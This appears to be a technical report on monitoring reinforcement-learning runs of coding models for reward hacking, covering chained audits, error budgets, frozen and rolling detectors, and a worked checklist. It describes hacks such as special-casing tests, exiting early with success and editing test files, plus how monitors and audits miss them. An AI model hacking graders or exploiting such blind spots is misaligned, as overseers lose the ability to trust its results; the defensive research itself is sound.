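A chained audit relies on an argument by induction. The starting checkpoint is a sound reference, and if one reference is sound and the audit based on it makes no mistakes, the next reference is sound too. If no audit makes a mistake, the last reference is therefore sound, however long the chain. A team can then hope to follow the policy far from its starting checkpoint without comparing the two directly.

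The argument holds only if every audit is right. If each audit is only probably right, the chance that at least one is wrong grows as the chain gets longer.

### Missed hacks

Suppose a run of 1,000 steps has an audit every 50 steps, so the chain has 20 links. New hacking arises in 10% of the intervals between audits, and an audit misses it 20% of the time. These rates are invented. Each link then has a 2% chance of letting new hacking into the reference, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

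1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

The audits still help a great deal, since hacking has an 88% chance of arising in at least one interval. But a third of all such runs would accept a corrupted baseline at some point. If the starting checkpoint also had a 5% chance of containing an unnoticed hack, that share would rise to 37%.

The next audit could in principle catch a hack that one audit misses. If every later audit had an independent 80% chance of finding each old hack, only the most recently missed hacks would remain, and the final reference would be corrupted in 2.5% of runs. If later audits never find old hacks, the figure stays at 33%.

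Old hacks are harder to find because auditors look for changes since the last accepted reference. If special-casing entered the baseline at 3% of passing rollouts and is still at 3%, it doesn't appear on the list of changes. If it has grown to 5%, reviewers may see the increase as more of a behaviour they have already accepted. The detector is also less useful, because its trusted set may now contain the hack.

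Clinical trials have a similar problem when patients switch treatments. If 10% of the patients in each group switch to the other group's treatment, the difference between the group averages shrinks to 80% of its true size. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, the chance of wrongly accepting a worse treatment can rise from 2.5% to as much as 8–10% when 10% of participants switch.

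### Shared blind spots

The 33% figure also depends on the audits being independent. In practice, the same people will probably run much the same tests each time. Suppose that in 20% of runs the team's checks miss all the hacking, and in the other 80% they catch all of it. The chance of at least one miss is then 0.2 × 88%, or about 18%. This is lower than 33% because the misses are concentrated in fewer runs. The average number of intervals with missed hacking is still 0.4 per run, but it is two in the runs where the checks fail.

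A shared blind spot does more damage when the team relies on repeated audits. If each audit misses a given hack 20% of the time, two independent audits both miss it 4% of the time. If they have the same blind spot, they both miss it 20% of the time, and a third audit of the same kind adds nothing. A second audit is therefore more useful if it uses different evidence, such as the effect of closing a loophole instead of the results of more hidden tests.

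The miss rate may also rise along the chain. When an audit catches a hack, the team closes the loophole and retrains, but a hack that no audit catches keeps earning reward. Over time, the remaining hacks will tend to be the ones the team's methods cannot find.

### Losses that every audit allows

A chain can also go wrong even when every audit is done correctly. Suppose a team tests two equally good checkpoints on separate sets of 1,000 hidden problems, and each solves about 60%. The difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If the team rejected every checkpoint with a lower score, it would reject about half of the equally good ones, so it has to tolerate some drop. But if each of 20 audits allows a true drop of one point, the true solve rate can fall from 60% to 40% over the chain.

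Medical researchers call this bio-creep. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by more than a set margin. If drug B passes against drug A, and drug C then passes against drug B, drug C may be much worse than drug A even though both trials were sound. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine prevention, recommends basing the margin partly on the original drug's trials against a placebo, so that later trials stay linked to the start of the chain.

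Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, estimated how much protection the usual margins give. For each of 174 trials, they simulated 10,000 more with the same margin and sample size. When they assumed that 69% of new treatments were truly worse than the standard, an average of 52% of those that passed were worse. When they assumed 50%, the average was 36%, and when they assumed 84%, it was 68%. The margins removed some of the worse treatments, but the share of worse treatments among those that passed depended heavily on the share among those that entered the trials. An audit with a tolerance will similarly accept more declines if training produces more of them.

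### Approval policies for medical software

The closest studied case to a chained audit is the approval of updates to medical software. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting manufacturers update diagnostic software under rules agreed in advance, without a new review each time. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated several such rules, measuring each model's sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it improved at least one measure and worsened neither by more than five points.

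In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures switched roles with each update. Every two consecutive updates therefore made both measures 1.25 points worse. In another, the proposals improved for 15 time steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives averages over 50 repetitions, and the counts include the original model.

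| Policy | What an update must be acceptable against | Slow decline: models approved | Slow decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: models approved | Rise and fall: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 1.0 | 78.8% | 1.0 | 69.7% |
| Baseline | The original model | 2.2 | 77.9% | 43.4 | 74.9% |
| Reset | The last approved model | 9.9 | 71.5% | 3.7 | 80.1% |
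| aACP-BAC | Every approved model | 2.0 | 77.8% | 2.9 | 79.9% |
| aACP-BABR | Every approved model | 1.9 | 77.7% | 2.9 | 79.9% |

Reset, which works like a chain in which each audit uses only the previous reference, lost more than seven points during the slow decline. Baseline, which works like a frozen reference, avoided that loss but did badly when performance rose and fell, because once the software had improved, an update could be much worse than the current model and still beat the original. A coding team that compared new checkpoints only with the starting one would have the same problem if hidden-test scores rose from 20% to 60%.

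The two policies that control errors compare each update with every model approved so far. aACP stands for automatic algorithmic change protocol, and BAC for bad approval count. A bad approval is one that is unacceptable against any earlier approved model, even if it is acceptable against the latest. aACP-BAC works as follows:

1. It gives each proposed update an error level, which limits the chance of approving it wrongly.
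2. It tests the update against the approved models from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure.
3. It keeps the sum of the error levels within a budget, which in these simulations was 0.2 for any window of 15 time steps. An even split would give each update about 1.3%.
4. It recovers the part of the budget spent on an update once that update's tests have left the window.

The policy doesn't need to divide an update's error level among the comparisons, because it can approve a bad update only by wrongly passing the first comparison that the update should fail, and the chance of that is at most the error level. Without a window, the policy would never recover any of its budget and would eventually be unable to approve much.

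aACP-BABR controls the ratio of bad approvals to progress. It divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new benchmarks, which are approved models that have been shown to beat the previous benchmark. Two new benchmarks in a window therefore triple the budget, from 0.2 to 0.6. Counting all approvals instead would let a manufacturer earn more budget by switching back and forth between two equivalent models.

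Both error-controlling policies, aACP-BAC and aACP-BABR, delay good updates. When the manufacturer retrained its model on a growing dataset, aACP-BAC approved 3.2 models on average and aACP-BABR 3.5, compared with 4.5 for Reset and 22.1 for Baseline. Average sensitivity over the run was 82.5% for both error-controlling policies, 84.0% for Reset, and 92.2% for a policy that approved everything. By the end, sensitivity was between 95% and 96% under all of them, because the improvements eventually became large enough to pass a strict test.

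When each proposal was four points better than the current model, aACP-BAC and aACP-BABR each approved 4.0 models, compared with 4.4 for Reset and 17.2 for Baseline. Average sensitivity was 75.3% for aACP-BAC, 75.7% for aACP-BABR and 77.1% for Reset. The paper's text describes a 4% gap between the final models of aACP-BABR and Reset, but its results table lists a final sensitivity of 80.2% for both. For a monitoring team, a similar delay in approving a new reference would keep the old one in use longer and cause more false alarms about new skills.

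### Changing data and reused tests

These policies control errors only if the models' relative performance stays fairly constant. Feng and colleagues also simulated updates that were worse on average but looked better at certain times. aACP-BAC finished with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for software that never changed. This is a concern for reinforcement learning, where the policy being trained keeps changing the rollouts that the team uses to judge it.

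*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) describes learning-to-approve, a method for data that change over time. It runs several approval strategies side by side, from very cautious to very permissive. After each batch of labelled data, it multiplies each strategy's weight by exp(−λ × loss) and rescales the weights to add up to 1, so strategies with higher losses lose influence at a rate set by the constant λ. The software can also decline to make a prediction, which incurs a fixed loss. If the data change by only a limited amount at each step, the method can keep the average loss below that fixed loss plus a chosen margin.

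No single strategy did best in all four of Feng's simulations, but combining twelve strategies did about as well as the best one, or better, every time. On ten years of hospital records, an unchanged model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10, while learning-to-approve kept the average loss at about 0.08. Approving every update did slightly better, at 0.075, but Feng considers that too risky in practice. In a training run, the nearest equivalent to declining a prediction is sending rollouts to human reviewers when no reference seems reliable, though this protection is limited by how many rollouts the team can have reviewed.

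A chain can also fail because the team reuses the same tests too often. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who proposed 50 updates, all worse than the original, and used each approval or rejection to choose the next update. When every update was tested on the same 100 cases, with a 10% error level for each test, the chance of approving at least one bad update was 75%. Procedures that corrected for the repeated tests kept that chance to 10%.

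The corrections can also block good updates. In a second simulation, with 15 tests of mostly good updates, a simple Bonferroni correction, which splits the error budget among all the possible tests, approved an average of two. Three methods that pass the unused budget from a successful test to later ones approved between 4.5 and 5.5. The simple correction is strict because each pass-or-fail verdict can change what the developer tries next, so the budget for a sequence of 15 tests must cover 32,767 possible tests. A monitoring team faces the same difficulty if it repeatedly adjusts a run after failed audits and checks it with the same hidden problems.

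### What the medical studies could measure

All these studies assume that someone can measure true performance on labelled data. A diagnosis may be slow or uncertain, but it is separate from the software's prediction. The peer-reviewed version of Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) considers only software whose predictions do not change the outcomes used to judge it. In a coding run, however, a hack that earns reward may also pass the team's hidden tests. It could then raise measured performance at every audit, and aACP-BAC would approve it each time.

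The statistical guarantees therefore cover random error in the measurements, not hacks that the measurements miss. Running ten times as many hidden tests reduces the random error but still misses a hack that passes all of them. Rejection also has a different effect, because a hospital that rejects new software can keep using the old version, whereas a team that rejects a checkpoint as a reference continues training the new policy unless it also rolls it back.

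The medical results are still useful for the parts of an audit that the team can measure well, such as the pass rate on problems with reliable hidden tests. They are also good evidence that a slow decline can go undetected through a series of reasonable comparisons.

### Setting an error budget

The chance of at least one mistake in a chain of audits cannot exceed the sum of the chances for each audit, even if the audits share blind spots. A team that wants to limit the total to 5% over 20 audits can therefore allow each audit a 0.25% chance of a mistake. If new hacking arises in 10% of intervals, each audit may miss it at most 2.5% of the time. A team that doesn't trust the 10% estimate should aim for a miss rate of 0.25%.

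Reviewers need to read surprisingly few rollouts to catch hacks they can recognise. Suppose a hack accounts for 1% of passing rollouts and reviewers always recognise it. Reading 161 random passing rollouts reduces the chance of missing it to 20%, reading 368 reduces it to 2.5%, and reading 597 reduces it to 0.25%. But if reviewers cannot recognise 5% of the kinds of hack that arise, no sample size will bring the overall miss rate below 5%.

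Tests for declining performance also need about 2.2 times as many problems when the error level drops from 5% to 0.25%, if the team wants to keep the same 80% chance of approving a given improvement. Without the extra problems, the team will reject more good checkpoints. It also needs fresh problems for each audit, or a correction for reusing them.

### Comparing with older references

A team can limit slow decline by capping the total drop from the starting checkpoint, such as at three points, as well as the drop allowed at each audit. The rise-and-fall simulation suggests that the team should also compare each new checkpoint with the best reference so far, or with every accepted reference. Comparing with every accepted reference takes 210 comparisons instead of 20 over 20 audits, but the team can reuse stored scores from earlier checkpoints if the test problems stay the same.

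Like a longer lag, an older reference reveals slower hacks. Suppose a hack's share of passing rollouts rises by 0.3 percentage points between audits. In a sample of 300, that is about one more hack at each audit, which looks like chance. After 20 audits, the share has risen by six points, or 18 hacks in a sample of the same size. A comparison with the starting checkpoint would show the full rise. For that comparison, the team should use particular behaviours and hidden-test results, since new skills may cause most of the frozen detector's alarms.

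### Fewer and deeper audits

Running fewer audits limits the total decline that can get through, since five audits that each allow a one-point drop can let through at most five points. It reduces the risk of missed hacking much less. With a quarter as many audits, each interval is four times as long, and the chance that new hacking starts during an interval rises from 10% to 34%. If each audit still misses hacking 20% of the time, the chance of at least one corrupted baseline falls only from 33% to 30%. If the team uses the time saved to reduce the miss rate to 5%, that chance falls to 8%.

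Longer intervals also make each audit harder, because there are more changes to sort. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this trade-off for chains of AI models. A trusted model, the Guard, vets a more capable one, the Houdini, which then serves as the next Guard. Each model has separate Elo ratings, as in chess, for the two roles. A Guard rated E_G beats a Houdini rated E_H with probability

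p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The Guard has to win at every step, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of its probabilities of winning each step. Suppose a Guard has an 800-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and the final model is 800 points more capable than the first Guard. If both ratings rise point for point with general ability, the chance of success is 50% with one step, 83% with two, 88% with five and 78% with twenty. Smaller steps are easier to win, but after a point, adding more steps lowers the overall chance of success. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, a single step is best.

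Engels and colleagues estimated the success rate for a 400-point difference in general ability in four games played by language models. The rate was 10.0% in the game closest to a code audit, where the Houdini hides a backdoor in a program and the Guard tries to find it. It was 51.7% for debate, where a judge who guesses is right half the time. They told the models to play these roles, so the figures may not apply to models that learned to deceive in training. They also treated the steps as independent, and acknowledged that dependence could make the errors larger or smaller.

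The same trade-off probably applies to a training run, where people and detectors carry out the audits, although these percentages don't transfer. More frequent audits are worthwhile only if the shorter intervals make each audit accurate enough to compensate for the extra links in the chain.

### Re-examining old checkpoints

A team that keeps every accepted checkpoint can correct an earlier mistake. It should store the whole reference, not just the weights, along with the audit notes. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, 21 sets of weights take up about 294 gigabytes.

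Suppose that in the audit at step 700, the team finds a new kind of hack, in which the program exits early with a success status. The team writes a check for this hack and runs it on all the retained references. The hack first appears in the reference from step 400, so every later reference is suspect, and so is every audit that relied on one. The last reference before the hack appeared is from step 350. The team should test every checkpoint instead of using binary search, since hacking can disappear and return, as it did in Wu and Tang's runs.

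The same stored checkpoints can reveal slow decline. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design*, a paper on finding the shortest effective course of treatment, avoids bio-creep by testing all the durations in one trial instead of comparing each with the last one accepted. A monitoring team can likewise test all its stored checkpoints on one new set of hidden problems, which is especially useful if the old problems have influenced earlier decisions.

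Once the team knows where the hack entered, it can easily return the detector to the step-350 reference. Rolling back the policy and retraining with the loophole closed takes more compute, because it discards 350 steps of training, half of the run so far. If the hack is still rare, the team could close the loophole but keep the current weights, using the old reference until a new checkpoint passes an audit.

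If the team rolls back, it has to repeat the seven audits from step 400 to step 700, bringing the total to 27. To keep the total chance of error at 5%, it would have needed a limit of about 0.19% per audit from the start. A team that expects to roll back should therefore reserve some of its allowed 5% for the repeated audits.

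## A monitoring plan for one training run, worked through

A monitoring team has to make most of its decisions before training starts, because it can't later recover checkpoints or rollouts that it didn't save. In this invented example, a coding model starts to learn two behaviours at the same step. Debugging from error messages raises one of the detector's scores by 0.5 per step for 20 steps, and special-casing the tests raises another by 0.1 per step for 100 steps, so each score ends 10 above where it began. Noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1, and the detector raises an alarm when a score is more than 3 above its reference.

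The table leaves out the noise and counts steps from the start of the two behaviours. In the last two rows, the team audits the step-50 checkpoint and then moves the reference.

| Reference | Alarm on debugging | Alarm on special-casing |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | From step 7 onwards | From step 31 onwards |
| Rolling, α = 0.1 | Steps 9 to 23 | None |
| 50 steps old | Steps 7 to 63 | Steps 31 to 119 |
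| Chained audit, correct | Steps 7 to 50 | From step 31 onwards |
| Chained audit, hack accepted by mistake | Steps 7 to 50 | Steps 31 to 50, then from step 81 onwards |

With the rolling reference, the gap levels off at v/α, which is 5 for debugging but only 1 for special-casing. With the 50-step lag, the gap for special-casing reaches 5, because the lag is longer than the 30 steps a hack of this speed requires.

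None of these calculations depends on which behaviour is the hack. A rolling reference flags behaviours that change quickly, whether or not they are legitimate. If the model had learned to special-case in 20 steps and to debug over 100, the rolling reference would have flagged the hack and not the skill.

The mistaken audit raises the reference to 5, the hack's score at step 50. The hack keeps growing, so the alarm returns at step 81 and the team gets a second chance to find it. If the team had made the same mistake at step 100, when special-casing had levelled off, the alarm would have stopped for good.

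Noise makes the first alarm earlier but less informative. If the noise is independent from step to step, the frozen detector has an even chance of raising an alarm about the hack by step 19. But noise alone causes an alarm about once in 740 steps, so a single alarm is weak evidence of a hack. If the team responds only to two alarms within ten steps, noise alone triggers a response about once in 60,000 steps, and the team typically notices the hack around step 25. The rolling detector would raise about two alarms during the hack's 100 steps of growth, often too far apart to satisfy this rule.

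### Reading a frozen and a rolling detector together

Running both detectors on the same activations, as suggested earlier, gives four possible readings.

| Frozen | Rolling | Likely causes | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | A sudden, recent change, such as a new skill, a fast hack or a new batch of tasks | Read rollouts from just before and after the first alarm, and run hidden tests on them |
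| Alarm | No alarm | A slow change, general drift, or a sudden change that the rolling baseline has absorbed | Use references of other ages to date the change, and audit it unless an earlier audit accepted it |
| No alarm | Alarm | A return towards the starting behaviour, or a faulty refit | Refit on a second sample, then look for behaviours that have become rarer |
| No alarm | No alarm | Ordinary behaviour, a hack that is still small or was there from the start, or one that the scores don't measure | Read random rollouts, and run tasks that the model can pass only by cheating |

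In the invented run, both detectors flag debugging from step 9 to step 23, and after that only the frozen one does. Special-casing triggers only the frozen detector, starting at step 31. At step 40, debugging (the skill) and special-casing (the hack) are therefore in the same row of the table. The team can tell from the alarm history that debugging arrived faster, but they have to read the rollouts to learn which behaviour is the hack.

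The third row applies only if the detector also flags falling scores. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a case that might produce this reading. In one run, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to hack, collapsed to almost no reward, and then learned to hack again more robustly. If a hack's score stays at 10 long enough for the rolling baseline to catch up and then drops to 0, the frozen gap disappears while the rolling gap becomes −10. A collapse in reward would probably change other scores too, so a real case may be less clear.

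### The checklist

This plan is for a run of 1,000 steps with 256 rollouts per step. The team reviews the run in windows of 50 steps, or 12,800 rollouts. The numerical limits are starting points to adjust after a trial.

Before training, save:

- the starting checkpoint, and the checkpoint from before any fine-tuning on worked examples;
- the trusted set, with the full text, the hidden-test results and a note of who checked each case;
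- the fitted detector for several layers, its threshold, and a separate group of trusted cases for resetting that threshold;
- 100 coding tasks that no honest program can pass, which the team never uses for training;
- a written list of the changes that the chosen references would miss.

During training, keep:

- a frozen reference, a rolling one with α = 0.1, references from 50 and 250 steps ago, and the last audited reference;
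- a checkpoint from every tenth step, which takes about 1.4 terabytes in total for a model with 7 billion parameters;
- the text and reward of every rollout;
- all detector verdicts separate from the reward.

For each window, review:

- every flagged rollout with an automated judge and the hidden tests;
- 30 flagged rollouts by hand, starting with those that the judge and the tests disagree about;
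- 30 random unflagged rollouts by hand;
- a few known hacks that a colleague has hidden among the others, to measure how many the reviewers miss.

Start an audit if:

- the frozen reference or the 50-step reference raises two alarms within ten steps about a change that no audit has accepted;
- the model passes any of the impossible tasks;
- the reward rises for two windows while the hidden-test pass rate doesn't;
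- the model starts to reason much more often about how a grader will score it;
- 200 steps have passed since the last audit.

Roll back:

- the detector, if an accepted reference turns out to contain a hack;
- the weights as well, if more than 5% of passing rollouts are hacks, or if closing the loophole removes over half of the improvement since the last accepted checkpoint.

The audit follows the steps described earlier. The team should derive its limits on missed hacks from the error budget for the whole chain. The person who decides whether to roll back should not be responsible for the run's schedule.

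A detector becomes less useful as independent evidence when its output feeds into the reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found that the accuracy of monitors used this way before training poorly predicts their accuracy during training.

The impossible tasks follow *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), which measured hacking with ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. After reinforcement learning in environments with loopholes, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b hacked 38% of the time on one part of the benchmark, up from 3%. A model that hacks 3% of the time has just under a 5% chance of showing no hacks on 100 such tasks. A model that cheats on some of them before training needs a different trigger, such as a clear rise above its starting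 rate.

Khursheed and colleagues also froze their threshold. They set it to flag 2% of honest passes by models before this training, then tested the monitors on hacks by models after it. The monitors caught a smaller share of hacks by models that had first learned to follow a written set of principles. A team that changes its training recipe should therefore retest the detection rate, even if the false alarm rate hasn't changed.

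### How much people have to read

Each reference flags about 128 ordinary rollouts per window at a threshold of 1%, 256 at the 2% that Khursheed and colleagues used, and 640 at the 5% in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. New skills add to these counts. If reading one rollout takes ten minutes, the 60 in the plan take ten hours per window, so an automated judge has to do most of the sorting.

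*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) provides some evidence that a judge can do this. Coding agents in the study could hard-code test cases or edit the test files. The researchers labelled hacks using held-out tests, a language model judge and a check for edited files, then compared the labels with human review. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on unclear cases. The held-out tests are still useful because they can reveal errors that the judge makes repeatedly.

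Reviewers read 30 unflagged rollouts per window, so they need ten windows to reach the roughly 300 that can rule out an average hack share of 1%. They could still miss a hack that began in the latest window.

On long tasks, the detector should score each command so that the reviewer knows where to start. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) collected 169 transcripts of AI agents doing research, 41 with natural hacks and 128 with hacks that the experimenters had inserted. The median transcript had 264 commands and over a million characters, but the median number of hacking commands was one. A reviewer who read a random tenth of a transcript's commands would have only a 10% chance of finding a hack that took one command.

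Planted hacks also provide exact labels, which is why the checklist includes them. If reviewers find all of 59 planted hacks, they probably miss fewer than 5% of hacks of that kind. This test works less well for a detector that reads activations, because the model reads the planted hack but did not write it.

Reasoning about the grader is a weaker trigger. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what their grader rewards, without special prompting. A model may do this and still solve the task honestly, so the team should respond with an audit rather than an immediate rollback.

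### Released runs for a rehearsal

Before relying on the plan, the team should test it on runs where other researchers have already identified the hacks. Golechha and colleagues trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on competitive programming problems with three known hacks: redefining equality, exiting early and altering the test report. They released the environments, the training settings, and some of the checkpoints and rollouts. They did not release their training code, which depends on internal infrastructure, but they provide a guide to repeating the runs with public tools.

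Some models learned about the hacks from prompts that described them and asked the model not to use them. Others learned from about 70,000 invented documents. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack during reinforcement learning, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models in the same way with the hacks disabled. A monitoring team can use these comparison runs to count the false alarms that ordinary learning causes.

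A model trained on thousands of documents about a hack may already process the hack as something familiar, so the team should calibrate two frozen references, one from before training on the documents and one from after.

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) tested one monitor on part of this series. The monitor read a model's reasoning to decide whether an irrelevant remark in the prompt had changed the model's choice of software library. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, it detected 75% of the changed choices before reinforcement learning and 25% at step 1,200. For the largest GPT-OSS model, it detected 88% before training and 92% at step 400. The samples were small and the monitor wasn't looking for reward hacking, so these results only hint that a fixed monitor's performance can change during a run.

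The spacing of the checkpoints is a bigger obstacle. Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested the Olmo model at steps 20, 100, 480, 1,000 and 1,200. With checkpoints this far apart, a team can compare a frozen reference with one that moves at each audit, but it can't reproduce a 50-step lag or a baseline that updates at every step. It should check which other steps are available, or repeat the run and save checkpoints more often.

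Deng and colleagues recorded much denser data, saving the text, reward and label of the rollouts at every step of 325 runs. Twenty of these runs involve special-casing of visible tests. The researchers plan to release the data but had not when they published the paper. The text alone would allow a limited comparison in which the starting checkpoint processes every rollout. The team could fit one detector on early text and another on recent text, although neither would measure the later model's own activations.

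The labels for these 20 runs are deliberately strict. A program counts as a hack only if it passes every visible example and fails every held-out test. The program from the start of this report, which returns 3 when n is 3 and 0 otherwise, would pass a held-out test with n = 31, because the 31st digit is 0, and would then count as "other". A detector that flagged it would be right, but a simple score would count the flag as a false alarm. The team should reread a sample of the apparent false alarms before comparing detectors.

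For a run in which hacking develops quickly, the team could use EleutherAI's *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, a model that has learned from documents how to exploit faulty program checkers. On some training sets, reinforcement learning leads it to hack almost every time within tens of steps, while on others hacking doesn't become dominant. The model is paired with djinn, a set of coding problems described in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*. Djinn has 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty checker, and one secure checker that can supply the true labels.

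The team can also use this model to test a starting checkpoint that already produces some hacks. With a prompt that asks it to hack, the model solves 7.9% of attempts honestly and exploits the checker in 2.1%. If the team built a trusted set from every attempt that the faulty checkers passed, about 21% of it would be hacks. The secure checker should remove most of these, so the team can compare a filtered reference with an unfiltered one.

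The rehearsal should also include an ordinary run. The European Open Source AI Index's *Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero Code* lists a coding model that the Allen Institute for AI released in December 2025 for research on this type of training. Nobody is known to have planted a loophole in its training, so most alarms should come from useful learning or drift. But without independent labels, the team can't assume that every alarm is false.

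### A head-to-head comparison

No published study appears to have tested frozen, rolling and audited references on the same training run. The coding environment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* would suit this comparison. The code is public, and the researchers trained the model both with and without the loophole, using ten random seeds. They also provide a medical chat task and a biography task in which hacking develops gradually, so the comparison could include slower changes.

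The test could go as follows:

1. Train the model with 12 random seeds, once with the loophole and once without it for each seed. Save the weights and rollouts at every step.
2. Use two of the seeds to choose the layer, the window length and the threshold rule, then leave these settings alone for the other ten.
3. Fit the same type of detector, such as the Mahalanobis distance, on the same number of trusted cases for each reference.
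4. Freeze one reference at the starting checkpoint, refit the second on the last 50 steps of high-reward rollouts, and move the third only after audits at steps 100, 200 and 300.
5. Score the same rollouts against all three references, using the current policy's activations each time.
6. Send the 60 highest-scoring rollouts per window from each reference to review, so that no reference gains an advantage by raising more alarms.

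Because the labels are known, the experimenters can simulate the audits. To simulate an audit that catches 90% of hacks, they remove a random 90% of them from the new trusted set. They can repeat this with 60% and 100% without retraining the model. They should also simulate a blind spot by leaving in every hack of one kind, since random misses alone would make a chain of audits look safer than it is.

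| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| False alarms | The share of honest rollouts above the threshold, reported separately for runs with and without the loophole |
| Missed hacks | The share of labelled hacks below the threshold, and the share that never reach review |
| Delay | The number of steps, and of hacks, between the point when 1% of rollouts are hacks and the first hack to reach review |

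An alarm about debugging shouldn't count as finding the hack. In the invented run, the frozen detector raises an alarm about debugging at step 7, but no special-cased program triggers one until step 31. If the experimenters counted any alarm, they would record the detection 24 steps too early. They should count a run in which no hack reaches review as a miss, instead of leaving it out of the average delay.

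Each run should count as one result, because rollouts from the same run are not independent. If two references were equally good, one or the other would win in at least nine of ten seeds only about 2% of the time. Detecting smaller differences would take more seeds.

The plan needs a moderate amount of compute and storage for a research group. Deng and colleagues used a very similar environment and report about 49 hours of A100 GPU time per run for Qwen3-4B, so 24 runs would take about 1,200 hours. They trained adapters instead of the full weights. An adapter the size of theirs takes up about 130 megabytes, so saving one at each of 400 steps requires about 53 gigabytes per run.

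The team should start with the runs without a loophole, because they could make the rest unnecessary. If the frozen detector rarely flags useful learning in those runs, the team can keep the simplest reference and spend its time reviewing alarms. Otherwise, it can use the simulated audits to estimate how many hacks an audit has to catch before moving the reference does more good than harm.
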